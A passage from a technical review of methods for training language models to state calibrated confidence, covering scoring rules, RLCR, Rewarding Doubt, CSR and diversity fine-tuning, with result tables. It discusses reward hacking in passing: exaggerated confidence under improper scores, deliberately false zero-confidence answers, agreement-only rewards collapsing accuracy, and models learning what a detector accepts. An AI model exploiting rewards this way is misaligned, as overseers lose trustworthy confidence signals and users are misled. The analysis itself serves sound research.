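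Models with a high refusal rate can also refuse poorly. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) trained models to decline questions about an image when the image lacks the evidence to answer them. Two fine-tuning methods raised the refusal rate to between 84% and 95%, but some responses mixed a refusal with other content. The models refused none of 176 ordinary requests to describe a picture. That control doesn't cover questions near the limit of what a model knows, where Zhu and colleagues found over-refusal.

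The learned behaviour can depend on the wording of the prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half the training prompts told the model to answer "I don't know" when a question was unanswerable. When the researchers removed that instruction from every test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. Later training can also weaken the behaviour. *AgentAbstain* cites a benchmark of about 35,000 unanswerable questions on which fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention 24% worse. *Abstain-R1* (2026) found that larger models were not consistently better at declining, and that a model with 3 billion parameters became competitive with much larger ones after reinforcement learning to decline.

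### Why an honest number can earn the highest reward

A model trained to refuse can only answer or decline, and R-Tuning's two labels, "sure" and "unsure", are hardly more precise. A stated probability tells the user more, but the training reward has to be designed so that the model doesn't score higher by exaggerating its confidence.

Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states a confidence of $q$. The Brier score penalizes the squared difference between $q$ and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average penalty is

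$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $q$, and the second is smallest when $q = p$, so the model does best by stating its real chance of being right. If that chance is 0.6, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 0.6, 0.33 for stating 0.9, and 0.40 for stating 1.

A scoring rule with this property is called proper. Some reasonable-looking penalties, such as the absolute difference between $q$ and the outcome, are not proper. Under that penalty, a model that is right 60% of the time would receive an average penalty of 0.48 for reporting 0.6 but only 0.40 for reporting certainty, so training would teach it to exaggerate its confidence. The logarithmic score is proper and gives a reward of $\log q$ for a right answer and $\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one. It punishes confident errors much more than the Brier score does, because a wrong answer scores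 −2.3 at a confidence of 0.9 and −4.6 at 0.99, while the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

These calculations assume that the answer is fixed. If training can change the answer as well, a model could earn a perfect Brier score by writing something obviously false and giving it a confidence of zero. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by adding the ordinary reward for being right. Their method is called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), and its reward is

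$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

where $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With an honest $q$, the average reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model should choose the answer most likely to be right and then state its true probability.

The logarithmic score wouldn't work in the same formula. An answer with a 60% chance of being right, stated with 60% confidence, would earn $0.6 - 0.67 = -0.07$ on average, which is less than the 0 earned by a deliberately false answer with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that the combination can work with other proper scoring rules if they are bounded, but the logarithmic score is unbounded.

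### Training on right and wrong answers

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence score. They compared it with detectors trained on the answers of a model rewarded only for correctness. These included a linear probe and a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to predict whether an answer was right.

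| Method | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Six other datasets: ECE | Six other datasets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness-only reward | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, with linear probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Same, with second model | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR was almost as accurate on HotpotQA as training with the correctness-only reward (62.1% against 63.0%). Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward, not from asking the model to think about its uncertainty. Giving the correctness-only model the same instructions to analyse its doubts only lowered its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

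After training on 15,000 mathematics problems, the detector had a higher AUROC than RLCR (0.78 versus 0.67), and both had an ECE of 0.10. RLCR also reached 0.78 when the model was first trained on 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis, but this lowered its average accuracy on other kinds of questions from 50.9% to 43.8%. Damani and colleagues did not include semantic entropy among the detectors, so their results don't show whether RLCR beats it.

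Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, did compare their training with a measure of agreement between samples. They used the logarithmic score, and avoided the problem of deliberately false answers by having the model write its answer first and rewarding only the confidence that followed, a whole number from 0 to 10. On TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave these results:

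| Source of the confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model before training | 0.346 | 0.586 |
| Agreement between sampled answers | 0.113 | 0.821 |
| Probe trained on correctness | 0.019 | 0.817 |
| Stated by the model after Rewarding Doubt | 0.023 | 0.859 |

Accuracy stayed at 63%. The probe matched the trained model on calibration but was slightly worse at ranking answers. Bani-Harouni and colleagues repeated the test on four other models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The probe had the lower ECE on all four, and Rewarding Doubt had the higher AUROC on three.

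The training carried over unevenly to other subjects. On medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11 and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. On everyday common sense questions, the trained model got better at ranking its answers by confidence (AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64), but its confidence scores were no more accurate (ECE stayed at about 0.29).

Learned confidence can also be incoherent. If only one answer to a question can be right, a model's confidences in different answers should add up to no more than 1. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers per question and found that the totals for RLCR clustered around 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded it on other datasets. A model might, for example, state 80% when it answers "G12C" and 70% when it answers "G12D". The user sees only one of these statements, so they can't notice the contradiction.

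These methods attach a number to a single answer, which is less useful when a model works through a long task. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of being right, the whole task succeeds about 35% of the time when errors are independent and 90% of the time when they always occur together. Accurate confidence in each step is therefore not enough to calculate confidence in the whole task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The models' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number, and averages over all steps hid overconfidence late in the tasks.

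### Training on the model's own variation

The training target can come from the model's own samples instead of an answer key. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) describe one such method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*. For each training question, the model writes ten answers. The confidence of each answer is the share of the other nine that don't contradict it, and a fixed table converts this share into a phrase expressing that level of confidence. A helper model then works the phrase into the answer, and fine-tuning teaches the original model to write all ten hedged answers.

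In the Sotorasib example, each of the six "G12C" answers agrees with five of the other nine, a share of 0.56, so it becomes "It is likely that the target is G12C." Each of the three "G12D" answers agrees with two of the other nine, a share of 0.22, so it gets "unlikely". The model will probably still answer "G12D" three times in ten, but now with a warning to the user.

Eikema and colleagues trained three assistant models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 5,654 questions from PopQA, a hard set of factual questions. They scored how closely the hedges matched the samples on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means no relationship. Training raised OLMo2 13B's score from 0.52 to 0.78, while asking the untrained model to express uncertainty gave 0.58. The gain was almost as large on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points with this version of the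 training. The researchers also compared 20 samples from before and after training to check whether the spread of answers had changed. The difference was only slightly larger than the difference between two sets of samples from the original model.

On PopQA, the trained 13B model labelled 34% of its own answers "impossible" because almost none of its samples agreed with them. In those cases, refusing to answer or giving no name would probably serve a user better.

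Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, train the model to state a number based on the spread of its sampled answers. To measure the spread, they convert the answers into vectors, build a matrix of the similarities between them, scale it so that its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ sum to 1, and compute its von Neumann entropy, $-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$. If answers in the same cluster had identical vectors and answers in different clusters had zero similarity, the nonzero eigenvalues would equal the share of answers in each cluster, and the score would equal ordinary semantic entropy. In practice, the score changes smoothly as answers become more or less similar.

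Jenane and colleagues then use Platt scaling to convert an entropy, such as 0.90, into the probability that the answer is wrong. They grade held-out answers and fit a curve $\sigma(As + B)$ to the results, where $s$ is the entropy. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for stating an uncertainty close to this probability. As in Rewarding Doubt, the answer is fixed before the model states its uncertainty.

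The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared the method with a reward based only on the Brier score. The models trained on TriviaQA and Natural Questions and were also tested on a new kind of task, the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

| Training | Factual questions: ECE | Factual questions: AUROC | GSM8K: ECE | GSM8K: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
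| None, but reasons first | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Brier reward | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Entropy target | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

The entropy target gave much better calibration than the Brier reward, but the two were about equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Calibration probably improved because the Brier reward compares each stated confidence with a single right or wrong outcome, while the entropy target is already a probability, so it is less noisy. The evidence comes from only one model. Like all question-level scores, the entropy target is also the same for every answer to a question, such as "G12C" and "G12D", so it doesn't train the model to express more doubt about the rarer answer.

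In *SAGE*, Shi, Zhang and Ye (2026) argue that ordinary semantic similarity is a poor basis for such targets. The numbers 52 and 53 have similar vectors, as do options A and B of a multiple-choice question, although only one of each pair can be right. Clustering separates them but makes the target jump whenever an answer crosses a cluster boundary. SAGE instead multiplies the smooth similarity between two responses by 0.8 if their final answers differ. Training then adjusts only the words that express uncertainty.

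In a test on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, this target worked better than semantic entropy under the same training method. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy in one high-confidence subset was 57% with SAGE and 18% with semantic entropy. On TriviaQA, the figures were 65% and 54%.

SAGE's calibration errors, which fall from 0.55 to 0.03 on TriviaQA, seem to measure agreement with the sampled target rather than with the truth. In one variant on mathematics problems, the model always stated zero uncertainty. The reported accuracies imply that it got at most 65% of the answers right, so an ECE based on correctness would have been at least 0.35. Shi and colleagues report 0.18, which is close to the average target of 0.19.

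### Faithful to the samples or matched to the truth

A model's stated confidence can be meant to reflect either how consistent its sampled answers are or how often they are correct. In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, a model gives the same answer to each question every time it is sampled, and 80 of its answers are right and 20 are wrong. The table compares three ways of reporting confidence on these questions.

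| Stated confidence | Average gap from the samples | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on every answer | 0 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 80% on every answer | 0.20 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 90% on 80 answers (72 right), 40% on 20 (8 right) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.75 |

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning is meant to produce the first row. Every sample agrees, so the model should write "certain" each time, including for the 20 false answers. Eikema and colleagues accept that their method does not stop a model from being confidently wrong. In their view, earlier training and tools such as retrieval should make answers correct, and fine-tuning for uncertainty should only make the model express the uncertainty it already has. This fine-tuning requires no answer key and adds no new facts that could disturb the model's other answers. But a user who reads "It is certain" will usually take it to mean that the answer is true.

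The method of Jenane and colleagues tends to produce the outcome in the second row. Platt scaling uses graded answers, so it can learn that answers with zero entropy are wrong 20% of the time. But it gives all 100 questions the same target because their entropies are identical. The targets are accurate on average, but the user can't tell which 20 answers to distrust.

Only training on correctness provides a direct incentive to address the third row. RLCR and Rewarding Doubt penalize a confident error even if the model would repeat it in every sample. They can succeed only if the model has an internal signal that distinguishes these errors from right answers. Tan and colleagues' probes did better than chance on self-consistent errors, which suggests that a weak signal exists. It is unclear whether RLCR or Rewarding Doubt uses it, because their average scores combine self-consistent errors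 with all the others.

For base models answering short factual questions, it may matter little whether training targets sample agreement or accuracy, since Nakkiran and colleagues found that the share of samples that gave an answer usually matched its accuracy. But Eikema, Jenane and Shi, each working with colleagues, trained assistant models, whose samples often agree more than their accuracy justifies. When that happens, a model that faithfully reports the agreement among its samples overstates its accuracy to the user.

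## Can training make agreement track correctness?

A developer can use training to change which of a model's answers agree, rather than to make the model report how much they agree. If right answers mostly match each other and wrong ones mostly differ, an ordinary disagreement detector becomes more accurate without being changed itself. Yu and colleagues attempt this with Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), which bases the reward on both agreement among answers and an answer key. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) instead fine-tunes a model on many wordings of each answer.

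### How stable is a stated confidence?

Both methods take the confidence from repeated samples rather than from a number the model writes. Yu and colleagues justify this by showing that the written number can vary when the answer does not. They sampled eight answers to one question from a Llama model trained with RLCR, which rewards accurate stated probabilities. Three gave the same correct answer, "Take It Easy", with different confidences. Across 1,000 questions, confidence also varied widely within groups of answers that meant the same thing.

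Models without confidence training tend to have a different problem, which is that their stated confidence hardly changes when the meaning of an answer does. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 of these models, and they scored only 0.03 to 0.07 on a measure of this sensitivity. Their confidence was very stable across equivalent answers, scoring 0.98 to 1.00 where 1 means no variation, but a model that wrote "95%" beside every answer would also be perfectly stable, and its confidence would be useless. Matta and colleagues found a related failure in a Qwen reasoning model. The probabilities it stated for the different answers to a question should have added up to 1, but the total was off by 5.1 on average.

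The form of the request can also affect the confidence a model states. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.126 between the confidences that models stated in two formats. *Look It Up* (2025) reports correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, but its test was milder because both prompts asked for a number between 0 and 1 and differed only in phrasing.

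Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily fix this. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that three untrained models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their answers to mathematics problems. When they trained one of these, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model had only shifted between a few high values. Training can adjust a confidence value only when the model writes it, so the less likely a value is, the smaller its update. A model that writes "0.95" in 99% of its samples therefore gets almost no training on writing "0.3".

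As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose fine-tuning the model on a wide range of confidences before reinforcement learning starts. The target for each answer is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the answer's score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model is right 40% of the time, a right answer gets a target of 0.7 and a wrong one gets 0.2. This improved calibration and discrimination under all five reinforcement learning methods they tried, so some of the weaknesses of stated confidence come from how developers train the model.

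Agreement between samples gives equivalent answers the same score by definition, but that score can change when the question is reworded. Matta and colleagues found an average change of 0.163 when they reworded factual questions without changing their meaning.

### The two parts of the reward

In CSR, the model samples eight answers to each training question. A judge model compares every answer with the answer key and with the other seven. Answer $j$ then gets the reward

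$$r_j = Q_j + \lambda\left[\,Q_j\,\hat{p}_j + (1-Q_j)(1-\hat{p}_j)\,\right]$$

Here $Q_j$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $\hat{p}_j$ is the share of the other seven answers with the same meaning. The first term is the ordinary correctness-only reward. The term in brackets is the agreement reward, weighted by $\lambda$. It is the share of the other answers that agree with this one if it is right, and the share that disagree if it is wrong.

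Yu and colleagues first define the agreement reward as a cross-entropy between each pairwise verdict and the answer's correctness. Both are either 0 or 1, so each verdict either matches the answer's correctness or doesn't, and rescaling the average gives the bracketed term.

Suppose three of the eight answers to the Sotorasib question are "G12C", which is correct, four are "G12D", and one names another wrong protein. Each "G12C" agrees with two of the other seven answers, so its agreement reward is $2/7 \approx 0.29$. Each "G12D" disagrees with four of the other seven and gets $4/7 \approx 0.57$. The remaining wrong answer disagrees with all seven others and gets 1.

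The agreement reward alone therefore ranks the right answers last. Adding the correctness reward with a weight of 1 changes the totals to 1.29, 0.57 and 1. The table shows the advantages that GRPO would compute from several rewards, including EMPO's. EMPO's reward for an answer is the fraction of the group's answers that are in the same cluster.

| Reward | G12C (right, 3 samples) | G12D (wrong, 4 samples) | Other (wrong, 1 sample) |
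|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Cluster share (EMPO) | −0.26 | +0.77 | −2.32 |
| Agreement reward alone | −1.03 | +0.24 | +2.14 |
| CSR, weight 0.8 | +1.23 | −0.93 | +0.03 |
| CSR, weight 1.2 | +1.10 | −0.99 | +0.65 |

EMPO makes the popular error more likely and nearly eliminates the rare one. CSR does the reverse, and at a weight of 1.2 it makes the rare error noticeably more likely, which is how it scatters wrong answers. The rare error would overtake the right answers when $\lambda > 1 + \frac{2}{7}\lambda$, or at weights above 1.4. Yu and colleagues use weights from 0.8 to 1.2.

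Making the wrong answers differ from one another could also help a majority vote. "G12D" wins the vote in this group by four to three, but if those four samples had each given a different wrong answer, "G12C" would have won.

However, the formula provides no training signal when all eight samples give the same wrong answer, because each gets a reward of 0 and every advantage is therefore zero. So CSR can discourage an error directly only while the model's answers to that question still vary a little. If the model already repeats the error every time, CSR has to rely on what the model learns from other questions.

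### Why the agreement reward fails alone

Yu and colleagues prove that the average agreement reward in a group is

$$\bar{r} = \alpha\,\bar{p}_{\text{right}} + (1-\alpha)(1-\bar{p}_{\text{wrong}})$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of right answers, $\bar{p}_{\text{right}}$ is the average agreement of the right answers with the rest of the group, and $\bar{p}_{\text{wrong}}$ is the same for the wrong ones. For the Sotorasib group this gives $0.375 \times 0.29 + 0.625 \times 0.66 \approx 0.52$. Eight matching right answers would score 1, but so would eight different wrong ones.

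A model that starts with few right answers is closer to the bad solution. Suppose the wrong answers all differ from each other. The average reward is 1 when none of the eight answers is right. It falls to 0.88 with one right answer, 0.73 with three and 0.71 with four, then rises back to 1 as more answers are right. A model that gets fewer than half of its answers right can therefore increase its reward by getting even fewer right.

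When Yu and colleagues trained Llama on the agreement reward alone, its accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 19% to about 3% within 2,000 training questions. Its AUROC then swung between 0.84 and 0.99, but AUROC means little when the model gets almost nothing right.

The correctness reward supplies the missing incentive, as long as the agreement reward doesn't outweigh it. The hardest case is a single right answer among seven different wrong ones. The right answer gets 1 and each wrong one gets $\lambda$, so the right answer earns more only if $\lambda$ is below 1. The weight $\lambda$ therefore starts at 0.8. It rises to 1.2 along an S-shaped curve, on the assumption that isolated right answers become rarer as the model improves. It passes 1 halfway through training, after which training discourages the right answer in this case.

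The rising weight made little difference. On Qwen, the final ECE was 0.115 with the S-shaped curve, 0.118 with a constant weight of 1, and 0.125 with a linear increase.

### What CSR changed

Yu and colleagues trained three assistant models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, on 10,000 HotpotQA questions. They withheld the paragraphs that normally come with these questions, so the models had to answer from memory. They then tested each model on 1,000 new HotpotQA questions and 1,000 questions from each of three datasets it had not trained on: TriviaQA, NQ-Open (real Google queries) and MS MARCO (web search questions). They sampled 16 answers to each question and converted the semantic entropy (SE) of those answers into a confidence, $\exp(-SE)$. The table shows Llama's results before and after training.

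| Test set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 18.8% | 27.0% | 0.295 | 0.098 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA | 66.8% | 66.7% | 0.077 | 0.067 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| MS MARCO | 35.8% | 33.9% | 0.200 | 0.157 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| NQ-Open | 44.9% | 44.6% | 0.119 | 0.110 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Correctness-only training raised Llama's HotpotQA accuracy further, to 30.8%, but its ECE was still 0.257 and its AUROC only 0.81. In all three models, average calibration over the four test sets was about the same or slightly worse after this training.

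In one published example, the question was who said that one man's vulgarity is another's lyric. The correct answer is Justice Harlan of the US Supreme Court. The untrained Llama named the comedian George Carlin in ten of 16 samples, with a confidence of 0.35. After correctness-only training, it named Carlin all 16 times, with a confidence of 1. After CSR, it gave eleven different names, all wrong, with a confidence of 0.11. A detector would easily catch the error after CSR, but a user who asked only once would still read a false name with no sign of doubt.

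Correctness-only training can have this side effect because it concentrates probability on whatever the model samples. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) observed that GRPO made a model more confident in both its wrong and right outputs. It attributes this partly to GRPO applying the same advantage to every token of an answer, even when the reward gives little guidance about which tokens should change.

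CSR's gains carried over to the three datasets outside its training but were smaller. Averaged over the three models, ECE fell by 64% and AUROC rose by 17% on HotpotQA, compared with 31% and 8% on the other datasets. Some of this transfer must come from internal signals of uncertainty. The model has no answer key at test time, so it can scatter its answers to the questions it gets wrong only if something distinguishes them from the questions it can answer.

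The method also improved discrimination in larger models, raising average AUROC from 0.76 to 0.83 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.80 to 0.83 for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-14B needed weights of 0.5 to 0.7 because the usual range reduced its accuracy.

### Better warnings, not fewer errors

Accuracy on TriviaQA barely changed for Llama and fell by about one percentage point for the other two models. The improvement there was only in flagging errors, since the models made at least as many as before.

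On HotpotQA, CSR raised Llama's accuracy but also its share of false answers. The untrained model refused to answer in 12.6% of its samples, and Yu and colleagues counted refusals as wrong. After CSR, it refused in only 0.1%, so false answers, excluding refusals, rose from about 69% of samples to 73%. Correctness-only training lowered them to about 64%. The CSR reward probably caused the drop in refusals. Refusals all mean roughly the same thing, so several in a group look like matching wrong answers, which CSR discourages.

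The refusals also make Llama's improvement in AUROC on HotpotQA harder to interpret. If the untrained model refused a question in all 16 samples, the scoring would count this as complete confidence in a wrong answer, although the user would have received a clear warning. Some of the rise from 0.71 to 0.91 may come from removing such cases. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen almost never refused and its AUROC still rose from 0.84 to 0.93.

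Users can benefit from these gains only if the system samples repeatedly for each question, but CSR reduces the number of samples needed. With CSR, Llama's AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.90 to 0.91 with 8, 16 or 32 samples, while the untrained model reached only 0.74 with 32.

Yu and colleagues also report large advantages over RLCR and Rewarding Doubt, the two methods that train the model's stated confidence. The table gives averages over the four test sets.

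| Training | Llama: ECE | Llama: AUROC | Qwen: ECE | Qwen: AUROC | Mistral: ECE | Mistral: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.173 | 0.747 | 0.259 | 0.788 | 0.201 | 0.743 |
| Correctness only | 0.186 | 0.767 | 0.258 | 0.782 | 0.206 | 0.748 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.197 | 0.777 | 0.122 | 0.760 | 0.133 | 0.802 |
| RLCR | 0.163 | 0.702 | 0.199 | 0.703 | 0.184 | 0.675 |
| CSR | 0.108 | 0.834 | 0.111 | 0.868 | 0.130 | 0.805 |

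This comparison is uneven because the two stated-confidence methods use a single answer per question, generated without random sampling, while the other three rows use 16 samples. The untrained models already had a higher AUROC than RLCR in all three families, so some of CSR's lead comes from the extra samples rather than training. RLCR was also trained with the HotpotQA paragraphs but tested without them.

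The definition of a correct answer also differed. For the sampled methods, a question counted as correct for AUROC if at least half of the 16 answers were right. Right answers necessarily agree with each other, which helps any score based on agreement. The clearest evidence for CSR is therefore its lead over the untrained and correctness-only models, which used the same samples, labels and estimator.

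That lead doesn't depend on semantic entropy. Yu and colleagues applied four other estimators, three of which measure word overlap instead of meaning, to the same answers. CSR had the better average in 23 of 24 comparisons. In the exception, a small classifier fitted to graded answers gave an ECE of 0.029 for Llama before CSR, slightly better than the 0.031 it gave afterward. So a developer with graded answers can get good calibration without retraining the model. But CSR still raised the classifier's AUROC from 0.75 to 0.79, an improvement in ranking that rescaling the scores cannot produce.

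CSR had a modest benefit over correctness-only training for a system that withholds its least certain answers. Yu and colleagues averaged the accuracy of the remaining answers over every possible cut-off. CSR raised this average from 0.622 to 0.636 on Llama, from 0.507 to 0.555 on Qwen and from 0.599 to 0.639 on Mistral.

CSR's advantage over correctness-only training almost disappeared when the models could read the relevant paragraphs. In that setting, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen on HotpotQA and tested it on HotpotQA and two other datasets of multi-step questions. Average AUROC rose from 0.713 before training to 0.780 with correctness-only training and 0.789 with CSR. Average ECE fell from 0.141 to 0.094 and 0.085, respectively. CSR therefore seems most useful for questions that a model must answer from memory and often gets wrong.

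### Training on varied wordings

Li and colleagues started from the errors that semantic entropy misses. They had LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct answer each question in SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, ten times. For about 12% of its hallucinations, all ten answers were identical. The figure would presumably be higher if it also included answers that match in meaning but not in wording.

Their first training method is supervised fine-tuning on several versions of each correct answer. A language model paraphrases the reference answer repeatedly, seeing all its earlier paraphrases so that it doesn't repeat them. A judge then checks that every version in the set means the same thing, and the researchers discard any set that fails.

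The second method uses DPO. The preferred output is a list of differently worded answers, and the rejected output is a list of nearly identical ones with the same meaning. The researchers tested each method alone and both in sequence.

These methods teach the model to vary its wording, not its facts, so it is not obvious why they should expose factual errors. A likely explanation is that when the model begins an answer differently, it still reaches the same fact if it has learned that fact well, but otherwise makes a different guess. The published examples fit this. Asked what colour the Denver Broncos wore in Super Bowl 50, the model answered "Orange" nine times before training, though the correct answer is white. After training, it gave answers such as deep blue, black and gold, and crimson and gold. Asked what electrolysis turns into oxygen and hydrogen, it answered "Water" nine times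 before training and kept mentioning water afterwards, though some of the new answers were clumsy, such as "Water electrolyte pair."

Semantic entropy rose for both right and wrong answers, but more for wrong ones. At a threshold that left 80% of right answers unflagged, the detector missed 33.7% of hallucinations on NQ-Open before the varied fine-tuning and 19.0% after it. On SQuAD, the share it missed fell from 30.3% to 22.4%.

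The benefit of variety looks smaller when the baseline is ordinary fine-tuning on one answer per question. The table shows averages over Mistral, LLaMA and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The first three columns give the AUROC of semantic entropy.

| Training | TriviaQA | SQuAD | NQ-Open | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.752 | 0.702 | 0.683 | 65% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.775 | 0.725 | 0.708 | 55% |
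| Varied fine-tuning | 0.794 | 0.736 | 0.717 | 58% |
| Varied DPO | 0.795 | 0.724 | 0.719 | 66% |
| Varied fine-tuning, then DPO | 0.807 | 0.750 | 0.727 | 58% |

Varied fine-tuning raised AUROC by 0.037 on average over the nine combinations of model and dataset, but ordinary fine-tuning alone raised it by 0.024. In two of the nine combinations, ordinary fine-tuning did better than varied fine-tuning by more than 0.03. Only using both varied methods in sequence beat ordinary fine-tuning in all nine combinations, by 0.025 on average.

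Differences of this size are hard to interpret because Li and colleagues report two different AUROCs for what appears to be the same detector. For the untrained Qwen model on TriviaQA, semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.732 in one comparison and 0.766 in another.

The sequence with the highest AUROC also made the model less accurate on TriviaQA, raising wrong answers from about 35 to 42 in every 100. This matters because a model can raise its AUROC by making new mistakes that are easy to detect, even if its old ones are no easier to catch. This objection doesn't apply to Varied DPO, which kept accuracy steady and still improved detection on TriviaQA.

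Li and colleagues used the entropy of a fine-tuned model's answers to predict which of the original model's answers were wrong. They describe the result as consistent transfer, but in five of the nine combinations the AUROC was lower than with the original model's own entropy, and for Mistral on TriviaQA it fell from 0.745 to 0.637. Fine-tuning seems to make a model's own errors easier to detect without producing a better detector for the original model.

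Raising the sampling temperature is a simpler way to get varied answers. Li and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models did better than models without fine-tuning sampled at temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2. However, they used the best of their three training variants in each comparison, which favours fine-tuning. More variety can also cause false alarms when a question has several good answers. When asked for one reason South Carolina gave for leaving the Union, a model answered "preservation of slavery" in some samples and "states' rights" in others. This variety raised the entropy, although the model's main answer was correct.

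### The opposite effect of rewarding certainty

EMPO and RENT reward a model for agreement or certainty on every question, whether its answers are right or wrong. In the earlier invented example of 70 easier and 30 harder questions, training on agreement left 30 wrong answers that a detector could not find.

If CSR worked perfectly on the easy questions, the model would always answer those 70 correctly. On the other 30, suppose it still gave the right answer 30% of the time but spread the remaining 70% evenly over ten different wrong answers. The entropy of each hard question would rise from 1.03 to 2.22. The model would then give 21 wrong answers on average, and a detector could flag all of them, along with 9 right ones. The TriviaQA results are well short of this ideal. Accuracy did not improve, but entropy became a better guide to which answers were wrong.

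Diversity-oriented fine-tuning is a less direct way to get the same separation as CSR. It adds variation to all answers and depends on the correct ones keeping their meaning, whereas CSR penalizes agreement only on answers that are wrong according to the answer key.

Reasoning before answering works against both methods. Althoubi found that it makes wrong answers match more often, and that Qwen3-8B gave 522 distinct answers to a set of 500 mathematics problems with reasoning off and 339 with it on. Yu and colleagues switched reasoning off when they trained and tested CSR on the Qwen3 models, so it is still unknown whether CSR can make wrong answers more varied in a model that reasons first.

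## Can a detector serve as the reward, and does it still work afterwards?

CSR needs an answer key, which most long answers don't have. A biography may contain sixty claims, and no dataset lists in advance which ones a model will make. A developer can instead train the model to get better scores from a detector. The developer may also want to use that detector to check the finished model, but by then the model has had thousands of chances to learn what the detector accepts.

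### Ranking answers by agreement or by a reference

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues built an early version of this in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023). They collected ten short biographies of each of 296 people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions. GPT-3.5 split every text into separate claims, which the researchers scored in one of two ways.

One method scored a text by how consistently a model answered questions about its claims. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, and Llama-1-7B answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of answers in the largest group with the same meaning, and the text's score was the average over its claims. The other method used a small model to check each claim against Wikipedia, and the text's score was the share of claims that Wikipedia supported. Whenever two texts for the same prompt had different scores, DPO training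 used the higher-scoring one as the preferred output. After training, the model answers without a detector.

The table shows the average number of claims per answer for Llama-2-7B.

| Training | Biographies: true | Biographies: false | Medical answers: true | Medical answers: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Ranked by agreement | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |
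| Ranked by Wikipedia check | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |

Ranking by agreement removed many false claims without outside evidence, but the Wikipedia check did better. On Llama-1, ranking by agreement raised the number of false claims per medical answer from 6.3 to 6.9, while true claims rose from 10.8 to 12.3. Ranking by agreement also can't discourage self-consistent errors, because they get a perfect score.

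Testing equivalence by simple word matching produced better training data than asking GPT-3.5 whether two answers meant the same thing. In one comparison on biographies, 84% of the model's claims were true after training with word matching, compared with 79% after training with GPT-3.5. Tian and colleagues suspect that word matching errs consistently in one direction, which does little harm to a ranking, while GPT-3.5 errs in both.

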